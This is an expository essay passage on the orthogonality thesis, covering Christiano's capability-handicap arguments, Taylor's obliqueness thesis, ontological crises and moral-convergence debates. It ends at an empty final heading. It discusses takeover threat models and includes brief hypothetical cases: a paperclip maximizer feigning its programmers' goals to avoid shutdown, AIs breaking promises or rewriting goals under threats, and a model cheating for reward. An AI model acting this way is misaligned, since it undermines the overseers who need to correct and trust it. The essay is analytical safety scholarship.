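Yudkowsky guessed at two kinds of failure Christiano might have in mind. One was that superintelligences could only optimize something like internal reinforcement, and nothing in the outside world. The other was that no efficient agent with a single goal could grow large or improve itself, because it would have no way to preserve that goal. Christiano said that both descriptions roughly fit, and that nobody yet understood the matter well enough to tell them apart. In his full reply on Arbital, he gave three more concrete possibilities.

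One argument concerns order inside the agent. A powerful agent may contain many processes that compete for its memory and computing time. Some may become good at spreading through the system whether or not this helps the agent's goal, much as cancer cells multiply at the body's expense. The agent then has to constantly suppress them. An agent that wanted only to reproduce and expand its influence might need to do less of this, because it could let its own character drift towards whatever spreads best. Christiano acknowledged that an agent may need such suppression to behave competently at all. In that case every agent would have to do it, and no goal would have an advantage.

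Yudkowsky, in *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, answers the related objection that agents that want resources for their own sake will always be better at acquiring them than agents that want them for making paperclips. He replies that pursuing one thing as a means to another, through several steps, is an extremely common pattern of thought. An agent that mines ore to make steel to build a factory already does this, and adding paperclips as the final step should add little difficulty. This is a good answer to the objection about planning, but Christiano's worry is that keeping rogue processes under control could be hard even if planning for paperclips were no harder than planning for power.

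Another possibility is that some useful algorithms can only optimize sensory data, such as a reward signal or a camera image. An agent might then have to spend a constant fraction of its resources on redirecting these algorithms towards things in the outside world. One possible reason, mentioned on Yudkowsky's page, is that an agent that retrains its own parts has to supervise them, and it may be able to do this adequately only for goals that depend directly on sense data. For example, it can't read the number of paperclips in the world directly off its camera images. Christiano suspected that this might be the problem of rogue processes in different words.

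Finally, a large system might need extra computation to pursue a complex goal. If orthogonality is literally true, Christiano thought, an agent almost has to be able to run arbitrarily large internal computations that are mostly independent of its goal. The part of a machine that solves equations, for example, would work the same way whether the machine made paperclips or splints. But perhaps this is impossible above some level of organization, and larger parts must have the goal built into their behaviour. Agents with complex goals would then have to do at least slightly more computation than agents with simple ones.

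Christiano imagines a system that devotes only 0.0000001% (one part in a billion) of its storage and internal communication to its goal. At that share, a component needs a million gigabytes of storage to hold a goal that takes a megabyte to write down, and smaller components have to work without the goal. A goal that takes only 100 bytes fits in a component with 100 gigabytes, so it can guide behaviour in components 10,000 times smaller.

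An agent could save space by storing a complex goal indirectly, for instance as "whatever is written in that envelope". Christiano replied that even the shortest such pointer might be longer than the simplest goals, which would still leave some loss of efficiency. The size of the loss depends on how many copies of the goal the agent needs. If all its parts can use a single copy, the loss becomes negligible as the agent grows, but if every component of a certain size needs its own copy, storing the goal takes up the same fraction of the agent's resources at any size.

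Cannon's semi-orthogonality hypothesis also links the complexity of goals to the complexity of minds. Cannon starts from a limit that Bostrom had already accepted, that a simple mind cannot hold a complex goal. On his chart of this limit, the impossible combinations fill an area of the same size and shape as the possible ones. But he gives no common scale for measuring goals and minds, so the chart does not show that half of all combinations are impossible. The limit also applies mainly to weak minds, whereas under Christiano's hypothesis a complex goal might make even the most powerful agent less capable.

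Cannon adds that a complex mind may be unable to have some simpler goals. Human intelligence is generally more complex than a butterfly's, yet the human body and brain may be unsuited to some goals that suit a butterfly. This is plausible, but it is a limit of one design, like AIXI-tl's restriction to sensory goals, and other designs might not have it.

### Why most failures would be bad news

Christiano wrote that "most plausible failures of orthogonality are bad news, perhaps very bad news," whereas people who doubt the orthogonality thesis often hope that highly intelligent machines will turn out to be kind. In his three examples, the advantage goes to agents that want to spread, agents that care about their own sensory input, and agents with simple goals. Human values are complicated, and they concern things beyond anyone's senses, such as whether other people are really happy or only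 appear to be. So if some goals make an agent less capable, human values are likely to be among them.

If agents could optimize only their sensory input, a goal about paperclips in the outside world would be as hard to reach as human values. But the paperclip goal is simple enough that carrying it through a large system would take few resources. So the kind scientist could be at a disadvantage to the paperclip scientist, and both could be at a disadvantage to a machine whose only goal was to multiply.

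Yudkowsky agrees on his page that this would be bad for alignment. Christiano remarked that he might in some sense be more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about controlling AI, and that his optimism came from faith in humanity and the AI community. His three examples are guesses, offered without evidence. He thought it more important that "we really don't know what's going on here", and said he would not be especially confident in orthogonality even if he couldn't think of any counterexamples.

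### What a handicap costs in a race

Yudkowsky suggested that if human values made an AI 5% less efficient, it would still be at no disadvantage in colonizing other galaxies, or in taking over the world during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. He thought the disadvantage would not be very large even if AI developed slowly.

Christiano examined this with a toy model. Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity is partly a matter of luck, and it follows a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of 2. This means that about two-thirds of projects are between half and twice as productive as a typical one. The calculation is easiest in doublings:

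1. Each project's luck is a normally distributed number of doublings with a standard deviation of 1.
2. The difference between two independent projects therefore has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 doublings.
3. A project with efficiency e starts log₂(e) doublings away from its rival. For e = 0.95, this is −0.074.
4. The chance that it finishes ahead is Φ(log₂(e) / √2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. For e = 0.95, this is Φ(−0.052), or about 48%.

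Only the 48% figure comes from Christiano. The other figures below are calculated from the same assumptions. The columns for 10 and 100 rounds assume that luck is independent from round to round and that the project with the higher average, measured in doublings, wins.

| Efficiency | Chance of winning after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48% | 43% | 30% |
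| 90% | 46% | 37% | 14% |
| 50% | 24% | 1% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 1% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A 5% handicap hardly matters in a single round of competition because luck matters much more. Christiano pointed out that over many rounds the luck averages out and the handicap remains. But if a project's luck were permanent, for example because it had hired an unusually good team at the start, more rounds would not make the handicap matter more.

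The result also depends on how much productivity varies. If the standard deviation were a factor of only 1.1, a 5% handicap would reduce the chance of winning a single round to about 35%. If it were a factor of 4, even a project with 50% efficiency would win 36% of the time. More competitors make a handicap worse. Among ten otherwise equal projects, a 5% handicap would reduce one project's chance from 10% to about 8.9%. That is a loss of about a ninth of its chance, compared with about a twenty-fourth when it has only one rival.

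Christiano combined the model with his other views and put the loss from a 5% handicap at perhaps tenths of a percent. He called this regrettable but far from catastrophic, and hoped that the world could avoid it by coordinating even a little. The model's harshest assumption is that the winner takes everything. If the projects instead shared the future in proportion to their productivity, a single 5% handicap would reduce a project's share only slightly.

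Larger gaps matter more, especially if they compound. In a separate essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano compares safe AI systems, which apply their efforts as their users would want, with unsafe ones. He measures a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task. He thinks there is a good chance that society could handle a 10% gap between safe and unsafe systems, since informal cooperation among researchers or light regulation might be enough, but that it is unlikely to handle a tenfold gap. He estimates that in today's economy, a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply an investor's relative influence by between 30 and 1,000 every decade. At the lower rate, unsafe systems that began with a thousandth of the resources of everyone else would have 3% as much as everyone else after ten years and 90% as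 much after twenty.

Christiano concludes that raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90% is worth more than raising it from 1% to 10%. The race model gives the same ranking. Going from 10% to 90% raises the chance of winning one round from about 1% to 46%, while going from 1% to 10% raises it from about one in a million to 1%. The ranking does not hold for a project whose lead is long enough that it could take ten weeks to do what a less careful project would do in one.

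The essay is about systems that people know how to build, and better research might close a capability gap between them. If the strong form is false, the problem would be more serious, because no research could entirely remove the handicap. Experiments that measure how much capability current models lose in safety training therefore don't settle whether a permanent handicap exists.

### The price of flexibility

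Christiano's examples are speculative, but engineers already give up speed or memory when they keep a machine's goal separate from the rest of it. A robot courier in a town with 1,000 road junctions could carry a map and search for a route on every trip. Like the planner with a free slot for its goal, it could go anywhere, but searching takes time. If the courier only ever goes to the hospital, it can instead store one direction for each junction, such as "turn left here", which takes 1,000 entries and no searching. But those directions are useless if its owner then wants it to go to the station. Storing directions to every junction would take 1,000 tables, with a million entries in all.

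Many reinforcement learning systems resemble the courier with a single table. They learn which actions are valuable for one reward, then act without planning. Engineers build them this way because planning from scratch at every step takes too much computing power. These systems do most of their computation during training, and engineers accept that they may perform badly if the reward changes. Such a system may also never learn facts that don't affect its reward, even if those facts would be vital for another goal.

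A system whose goals are fully separate from its intelligence is therefore at one end of a trade-off, where it is as flexible as possible but gives up the most capability. People and current AI systems are somewhere in between. If very capable systems still have to give up a lot of capability to be flexible, the future may contain a huge number of narrow specialists, but if they give up only a little, a few general systems could do everything.

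Mathematicians have studied how much exploration an agent needs to be ready for every possible reward. The agent explores an environment before learning what its reward will be, and must then find a nearly optimal policy for that reward. The algorithm in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) can do this for any number of rewards, but when high accuracy is needed, the amount of exploration grows with the square of the number of environment states. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth. Up to a constant factor, an agent that must be ready for every possible reward needs at least S²AH³/ε² samples, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ε the largest acceptable shortfall from the best policy.

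The same paper shows that preparing for a limited set of rewards takes much less data. If the number of possible rewards grows only polynomially with S, A and H, the main term falls to SAH³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 states, this makes the main term 1,000 times smaller. A smaller term still contains S², but it grows only in proportion to 1/ε, so it matters less as the required accuracy increases.

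The added difficulty also depends on how much different goals have in common. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that learning without a known reward is no harder than learning with one in linear Markov decision processes, where a fixed list of features describes both what actions do and what rewards they earn. What an agent learns about these features is useful for every reward they can describe. The less favourable result for arbitrary rewards includes goals that treat each state differently and share no pattern. Goals that people might give an AI probably share a great deal, since curing diseases and making paperclips both require chemistry.

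Researchers have also built agents, called behavioural foundation models, that accept new rewards without further training. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the policies these agents choose are often suboptimal. But the agents have usually learned better policies than the ones they choose, and searching for a few steps of practice can find them. The paper tested this on four existing methods in navigation and movement tasks.

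*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to how the agent translates a reward into its internal description of the task. The usual method, least squares, minimizes the total error over all the recorded states, so it can get the few high-reward states wrong, although these matter most to the goal. The paper proposes a different calculation that improves performance substantially with almost no extra computation. Some of the performance loss that seemed to come from flexibility was therefore due to a poor translation method, and engineers may be able to reduce the loss further.

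### Choosing a goal and changing a goal

Flexibility requires extra resources only in systems that can change their goals while running, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about which goals a designer can choose. A courier that delivers to the hospital needs a table of directions with 1,000 entries, and so does one that delivers to a paperclip factory. Neither courier can switch to the other's destination, but the designer could have built either one with the same number of table entries. A world of efficient specialists that can never change their goals would be consistent with the strong form of the thesis.

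Specialization may even support the strong form. In Yudkowsky's comparison, the superintelligence that makes paperclips for pay has other goals, so it must keep skills that are useless for making paperclips. The agent that wants only paperclips can drop those skills and use the space for something else. The research on flexible agents does not count against the strong form, because it compares agents that know their goal in advance with agents that do not.

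The argument weakens some of the constructions that defenders of orthogonality use. If separating an AI's intelligence from its goal makes it less capable, Armstrong's combination of an Oracle with a human-level AI could have any goal but might lose to a rival whose intelligence and goal had developed together. Designers who wanted to match the rival would have to develop a new specialist for each goal, which might not be equally easy for every goal.

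However, the most capable agents may not be able to specialize very much. A paperclip maximizer that runs mines, designs factories and negotiates with governments has to take up and drop thousands of instrumental goals. It must therefore devote considerable resources to flexibility, and so must an equally capable machine with a different final goal, such as curing diseases. Both can still use shortcuts that suit their final goals, but those shortcuts may account for only a small part of what either machine can do.

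## The case that goals change as understanding grows

A goal might also be hard to combine with high intelligence because it changes as the agent learns. Taylor's obliqueness thesis is based on this idea. It denies both Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis and what she calls the diagonality thesis, the claim that final goals converge to a single point.

Taylor thinks real agents don't divide neatly into values, which learning leaves unchanged, and beliefs, which learning makes more accurate. She reasons that they would if orthogonality were the whole truth. In her view, much of what guides agents changes as they learn, but not in a way that leads them all to the same result. She calls these parts of an agent oblique.

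### The length of an agent

Taylor reads the strong form as implying something about the length of computer programs:

length of agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

The constant allows for the code that connects the two parts, and it must be the same for every pairing. Taylor objects that a goal can reuse concepts the agent already needs to understand the world.

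Suppose a planner and its world model take up 10,000 bits, of which 300 define a living cell. One agent's goal is to maximize the number of living cells. Another's is to maximize the number of "glorps", where a glorp is an arbitrary shape that the machine has no other reason to recognize. Each goal takes 320 bits to write out from scratch, with 300 defining the object and 20 giving the instruction to maximize it. With a constant of zero, the formula gives 10,320 bits for both agents. But the cell maximizer needs only about 10,020 bits, because it can point to the definition it already has. The glorp maximizer needs the full 10,320, so no single constant makes the formula correct for both agents.

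If each extra bit halves a program's weight, as in AIXI, the cell maximizer gets 2^300 times the weight of the glorp maximizer. Taylor concludes that some combinations of intelligence and goal are much more natural than others.

Shared concepts do make the sum inaccurate, but they do less damage to Yudkowsky's claim. They can make an agent much shorter than the formula implies, but not much longer. The only extra length in the glorp maximizer is the definition of a glorp, and 300 bits is very little in a machine that takes up billions. The overlap matters more for predicting which agents are likely, but only if the process that produces agents favours short programs.

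### Why Taylor also rejects a single destination

Taylor also argues that the form of an agent's preferences depends on its intelligence. Weak agents can't carry out the planner's full calculation, so they tend to have patchy, inconsistent preferences. Highly intelligent agents have a reason to remove the inconsistencies, because others could exploit them, as with the circular trades in tea, coffee and juice. Taylor is right, but Yudkowsky's position didn't depend on agents with circular preferences, and wanting paperclips is as consistent as wanting people to be healthy.

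Taylor also argues that a difference in beliefs can be offset by a difference in values, so that two agents who differ in both still make the same choices. Suppose two robots are deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The first thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. The second thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain. If the first robot values carrying the umbrella at 6 in rain and 4 in dry weather, and leaving it at home at 0 in rain and 8 in dry weather, its expected scores are 5 for carrying it and 4 for leaving it. The second robot's are 3.33 and 2.67. The second robot's scores are always two-thirds of the first's, so they always make the same choice.

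Intelligence clearly limits what an agent can believe. Taylor argues that if the same behaviour can come from different mixtures of belief and value, intelligence probably limits values too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. The argument shows that an observer may be unable to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, but an engineer who writes the beliefs and the goal separately can still choose the goal.

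Taylor models a reasoner with limited time using logical induction, an algorithm that estimates the probabilities of mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A growing number of programs bet on the statements in a market, and a theorem prover resolves the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so their prices could end up almost anywhere. Two ideal reasoners could therefore disagree about them forever, which Taylor counts as evidence against convergence to a single endpoint. She adds that the standard theory of rational choice does not specify the utility function, and that paperclip maximizers seem coherent.

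However, even the prices of unprovable statements change as the market makes them consistent with other prices, and it is hard to know in advance which statements are unprovable. If a designer added a symbol for "how good this outcome is", the market would revise its judgments about that symbol too. The agent's values would then change as it thought, without converging on a point fixed in advance. This is a good model of obliqueness, but only for agents that treat their goal as something to estimate. The planner that can be given any goal keeps U outside the market, so the market's revisions don't change it.

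Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, or almost diagonal, while one reader suspected 60 degrees. She concedes that the question behind such a number is unclear. Her thesis allows goals to change in different directions, whereas *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* claims that competition favours goals whose pursuit involves becoming more intelligent.

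### When a better theory discards the goal's concepts

An agent's ontology is the set of basic concepts it uses to describe the world. Taylor argues that more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, and that goals depend on the ontology used to state them. A machine might, for example, want as many years of human happiness as possible and have learned only Newton's physics.

1. In Newton's physics, the same time passes everywhere, so all good clocks agree. The machine's utility function U counts happy years in this universal time.
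2. The machine finds that its predictions about fast-moving clocks are wrong. Einstein's theory of relativity gets them right, so the machine adopts it.
3. Relativity has no universal time. How long a life lasts depends on whose clock measures it, so the number that U needs no longer exists in the machine's world model.
4. The machine has to find a replacement for that number before it can compare policies that involve fast travel.

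Suppose a person spends their whole life on a spaceship moving at about 87% of the speed of light and lives 80 happy years by their own clock. Clocks on Earth will measure that life as 160 years. The effect is symmetrical, so the ship's clocks will also measure an 80-year life on Earth as 160 years.

| What the machine counts | Life on Earth | Life on the ship | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
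| Years on the person's own clock | 80 | 80 | Ignore how fast people travel |
| Years on Earth's clocks | 80 | 160 | Put happy people on fast ships |
| Years on the ship's clocks | 160 | 80 | Keep happy people on Earth |
| Nothing, since universal time does not exist | 0 | 0 | None |

The first three choices fit the old goal equally well, because all the clocks agree almost perfectly at everyday speeds and the old goal doesn't specify which one to use when they disagree. "Keep the same goal" therefore has no unique meaning here. Most people would choose the person's own clock, because the happiness is theirs. That is a good reason, but it depends on a view about why happiness matters, which the machine can't get from either theory of physics. The machine could also refuse to give up Newtonian physics, but then it would keep making bad predictions about fast-moving things.

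Some goals have no reasonable replacement. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then discovers that heaven does not exist. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) argues that some utility functions do not correspond coherently to the physics of our universe, and adds that Bostrom and Yudkowsky readily admit this. Such goals do little to support the extra-strong thesis, because Yudkowsky's comparison already excludes goals that nobody could achieve.

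### Translating a goal

To treat the problem mathematically, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, models each ontology as a finite set of hidden states. The agent's actions move the world from state to state with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations. The agent has a utility U(r) for every state r of its old model. De Blanc looks for a translation φ that gives, for each state s of the new model, the probability φ(r | s) that it corresponds to the old state r. The new utility is then the average of the old ones:

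U′(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U(r)

To find φ, de Blanc searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly the prediction it would have made directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. He measures the mismatches with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and looks for the pair with the smallest total.

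He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one and split the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third positions. The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

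The same translation gives a less obvious answer if the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left. The new second position would be worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5, so the agent would now place some value on a position that its old model did not contain.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to finite models, needs too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Taylor raises a deeper objection, that any translation has to distort something, because new theories in physics have not simply agreed with the old ones and added detail. A designer can choose a measure of distortion and minimize it, but Taylor thinks the choice of measure is more a matter of preference than of rationality.

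Colthurst (2013) shows how such a choice can affect behaviour. A robot lives on a line with positions 0 to 9 and values each position at its number. It then learns that there are 100 positions, 0 to 99, with ten new positions for each old one. If it gives each new position the value of the old one it belongs to, positions 40 to 49 are all worth 4 and position 50 is worth 5, so a robot at 40 gains nothing by walking to 49. If it divides the new number by ten instead, every step towards 99 is an improvement. A reader replied that de Blanc's φ uses probabilities, so the values need not jump like this. That is correct, but a designer still has to decide whether smoothness matters.

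Colthurst calls such considerations meta-preferences, and suggests smoothness, symmetry and simplicity as examples. He also thinks the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how to translate the old one. Relativity, for instance, has formulas for combining velocities. It also has formulas for converting one clock's readings into another's, but they don't determine which clock the happiness machine should use.

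Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, an agent that values X and learns that X consists of Y should value Y in the same way. Someone who values warmth loses nothing on learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles, because warmth always was that motion. The rule is less helpful if the person also counted the "heat" of chilli peppers as warmth, because they then have to decide whether both kinds still matter. Arbital presents the rule as advice, not as a prediction of what agents will do, and concedes that an agent that stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as self-consistent as one that valued the motion of particles.

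Yudkowsky's test with the paperclip-buying aliens helps show what these difficulties mean for the strong form. If aliens paid you for years of human happiness, relativity would make you unsure which years they would pay for. The difficulty would then come from the goal itself, and wanting happiness for its own sake wouldn't add to it. Taylor replies that your beliefs about what the aliens will reward would also change as you became more intelligent, and would partly depend on where you started. Her reply gives us reason to doubt that an agent will keep exactly its original goal, but it doesn't show that an intelligent agent can't have a strange goal.

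Human values may be harder than paperclips to translate into a new picture of the world. A paperclip is still a piece of bent wire after we learn that wire is made of atoms. Arbital lists moral responsibility, happiness and goodness among the things people might struggle to fit into a scientific picture of the world. Taylor thinks a superintelligence can't be aligned with the values people already have, because any translation would differ from the original. One of her critics replied that the failure to find a satisfactory translation so far is very weak evidence that none exists.

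### Changing a goal to win trust

An agent might also change its goal deliberately. Miller and colleagues, who imagined a paperclip maximizer that adopts its programmers' wishes to avoid being switched off, explain the mechanism with a simple game. An AI promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Suppose her help is worth 100 paperclips to the AI and giving the reward uses up 10. Once Alice has helped, the AI does better by withholding the reward, which leaves it with 100 paperclips instead of 90. Alice foresees this and does not help, so the AI gets nothing.

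Now suppose the AI visibly rewrites its goal so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 50 paperclips. Breaking its promise would then be worth 50 paperclips to it and keeping it would be worth 90, so Alice can trust it. The AI ends up with 90 paperclips instead of none, which is better even by its old goal.

The best change depends on the situation. An AI that cannot lie also finds it hard to keep secrets. If it would announce that its castle is strong, an attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. A series of changes can also end badly. In one of the paper's stories, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer agree to value both objects equally. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Both agree, because the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip under their new shared goal. The former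 paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, although it accepted each change willingly. It could have avoided this by making its first change on the condition that any later change must also be good by its original goal.

How much an AI changes its goal depends on its rivals. If it faces a few powerful agents, it will probably modify its goal somewhat. If many equally advanced AIs are competing to survive and cannot coordinate, the paper predicts that each will replace nearly all of its original goal with whatever goal best influences the others.

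Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to orthogonality, although they acknowledge that one could treat many of them as exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their goals. They prefer to count them against orthogonality because a smarter AI understands game theory better, so its eventual goal depends on its intelligence. But the cases don't refute Miller and colleagues' weak version of orthogonality, which only has to hold in some environment rather than every environment, and that version is enough to support Yudkowsky's weak form.

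They do not refute his strong form either. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would have the same trouble getting Alice to trust it, so the trouble does not come from wanting paperclips for their own sake. An AI might also solve the problem without changing its goal, for instance by giving the reward to a third party before Alice decides.

### Intelligence that developed together with its values

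Two arguments from 2026 start from how minds develop. The LessWrong post *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* distinguishes the goals an observer might attribute to something from the goals it represents to itself. An observer could treat a growing ice crystal as having the goal of spreading, but the crystal does not represent that goal. Animals want food, safety and mates, and do not usually set out to spread their genes. Evolution favoured those wants, and the beliefs needed to pursue them, because they led to offspring.

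The post concludes that goals and beliefs develop together under selection, and presents this as encouraging for alignment because it narrows the range of agents that training is likely to produce. Training may narrow the range in this way, but that is good news only if the remaining agents are ones we would want. One commenter doubted that language models need beliefs that fit their behaviour in this way. A model trained to cheat for reward might justify itself as a security consultant in one conversation and as an over-literal genie in the next, whichever was convenient.

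*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and argues that intelligence cannot work without values to guide it. It starts from the frame problem, the impossibility of checking everything that might be relevant to a decision. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player would have 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, sequences to consider. A 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10^2000 forms. Animals cope because their senses, feelings and habits direct their attention to what has mattered for survival. The paper argues that language models cope similarly, by learning which continuations of a text people find plausible. Since people's values shape what they write, the models absorb values and knowledge together.

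The paper argues that a language model asked to maximize paperclip production would never propose using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. It also argues that an AI forced to judge everything by one utility function would face the frame problem again, and so could not become powerful enough to threaten humanity.

Chess is an awkward example for this argument, because chess programs beat the best human players while pursuing the single goal of winning. They learn or calculate which positions are promising and ignore most of the rest, so they don't need to examine 4 × 10^88 sequences. A paperclip maximizer could likewise learn what tends to matter for paperclips. The frame problem shows that a capable agent needs some guide to relevance, but that guide can consist of instrumental goals and need not include kindness. The argument about text has a similar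 weakness, because a model that learns from human writing also learns how murderers talk in novels. That argument gives a good reason to expect language models to pick up human values along with human knowledge, but not to expect that they could act only on those values.

### Designs that would not drift

Defenders of orthogonality can accept much of this, because the weak form requires only one suitable design for each goal, and drift in some kinds of agent doesn't rule out other designs. One commenter argued that Taylor's case doesn't refute the weak form, since an agent of any intelligence should be able to have any coherent goal if its ontology closely matches reality. An agent that understood relativity from the start could have a goal that specified the right clock. The work on agents that approve their own successors also suggests that self-examination need not change such a goal.

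Taylor is more interested in which agents are likely than in which could exist. She warns that simple attempts to separate beliefs from values tend to fail as computing power grows, because some internal process with its own aims takes over, much like the rogue processes that worried Christiano. She accepts that a successful separation might be possible, but expects it to look very different from these attempts. The commenter was confident that designers could build something like an immune system against these processes. Taylor has not ruled this out, though nobody has shown that it can be done for a highly capable agent.

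The defenders' reply is less useful to people who have to build the agent. De Blanc points out that programmers can write a goal by hand only in concepts they understand, and they may not understand the concepts a machine learns for itself. He suggests that they could specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before switching the machine on. That would work only if the family included whatever theory the machine eventually came to believe.

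## The case that capable minds converge on particular goals

If goals change as agents become more capable, the goals of different agents might all change in the same direction. Some people have defended this idea by arguing that there are moral truths, which any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey. Others have argued that agents compete, and that those with certain goals win.

The two arguments predict opposite outcomes for people. A machine that obeyed the true morality would probably not turn people into paperclips, since most moral views forbid it. A machine that had won a long competition would care about its own intelligence or survival, and might treat people as raw material. So even if we proved that goals converge, we still wouldn't know whether people would be safe.

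### From moral truth to moral behaviour

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* divides the moral argument into three premises:

1. There is an objectively true morality (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is (moral cognitivism, as Häggström uses the term).
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality will act on it (moral internalism).

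If all three are true, a paperclip maximizer that becomes intelligent enough will give up paperclips for something better. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it.

A realist can defend cognitivism by comparing morality with mathematics. A machine capable of taking over the world would know calculus, even though nobody can see or touch a number, so perhaps it would discover moral facts by similar reasoning. But mistakes in mathematics tend to lead to contradictions or engineering failures, while a mistaken moral view might be consistent. Two careful reasoners who started from different moral assumptions could each remove every inconsistency and still disagree, with no further test to show which was right.

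A machine that gets ethics right knows that murder is wrong, but realism and cognitivism imply nothing about what it will do. Häggström imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to win at Go. It may correctly work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the total amount of pleasure in the world. It can accept both conclusions and keep pursuing its goal, because it cares only about Go. Only internalism connects the machine's moral beliefs to its behaviour, so a defender of orthogonality can accept the other two premises and still hold the thesis.

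The argument also requires a strong form of internalism. If knowing that an act is wrong always makes an agent reluctant to do it, but only slightly, a machine with a much stronger desire for paperclips will do it anyway. Similarly, many people believe they should give more to charity but don't.

The realist can reply that people fail to act on their moral judgments because of weakness of will, which a perfectly rational machine would not have. But this depends on what "rational" means. If a rational agent is by definition one that does what it has most moral reason to do, then internalism is true of rational agents. A machine could still be superb at prediction and planning without being rational in that sense, and Bostrom's thesis covers such machines.

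### Would a superintelligence be good at ethics?

In a 2021 article in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, Müller and Cannon argue that the standard case for fearing superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise of that case is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that such AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon say the first premise is about general intelligence, which covers all the cognitive abilities people have, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. They argue that because ethical reasoning is one of the abilities people have, a superintelligence would be better at it than we are, and would surely see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and change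 its goal.

They consider four ways to resist this conclusion: the AI might be unable to reflect on its goals, might be able to but never do so, might reflect on them but never revise them, or might revise them but not act on the new ones. Häggström rules out the first because a superintelligence can by definition think about anything people can, and the last because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often an AI would reflect on its final goals, which may depend on its design.

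Häggström answers that reflection would rarely lead an AI to revise its goal. A paperclip maximizer would judge any new goal by its present one, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder. The exceptions are bargains and threats. For example, a more powerful AI might promise to build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer changes its goal, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds otherwise. The maximizer would still be switching for the sake of paperclips. Häggström cannot think of any part of intelligence that does not serve some goal, so he sees no need for a second kind of intelligence.

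Müller and Cannon object that this draws an arbitrary line around what the AI can think. Their Go player is supposed to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, so they ask why it would never realise that killing everyone is bad. Häggström replies that it can consider the idea and reject it. Becoming more intelligent makes some ideas harder to believe because they are false, such as the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same, and a highly intelligent Go player will not believe that it is.

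This reply assumes that "bad" has no meaning independent of the machine's goal, which moral realists deny. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximizer could not move beyond its narrow outlook and find a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a true paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along. He now admits that this answer is partly circular. It assumes that intelligent agents can have fixed final goals, an assumption that proponents of the moral argument reject.

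The distinction between two kinds of intelligence doesn't settle the debate, because the Go player's understanding of ethics will change what it does if internalism is true, but will otherwise be one more body of knowledge for it to use.

### What the true morality might demand

A machine that obeyed the true morality could still be a disaster for people. Häggström cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which considers the possibility that pleasure is all that matters. If so, a moral superintelligence would convert as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. It would convert us too, because human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies become hedonium. But that compromise is possible only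 if designers can still choose the machine's values, because a machine compelled to maximize pleasure would convert the Milky Way too.

Häggström is sceptical of the three premises but thinks we should assign them some probability. Suppose someone gives each premise a 50% chance, given the ones before it. The chance that all three are true is then 12.5%. If their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe was otherwise 30%, and they assume that a moral machine would be completely safe, their estimate falls to about 26%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a moderately plausible argument for moral convergence does little to reduce the estimated danger. Anyone relying on it for safety needs to be confident of all three premises, and also of what the true morality implies for us.

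### Competition as a source of goals

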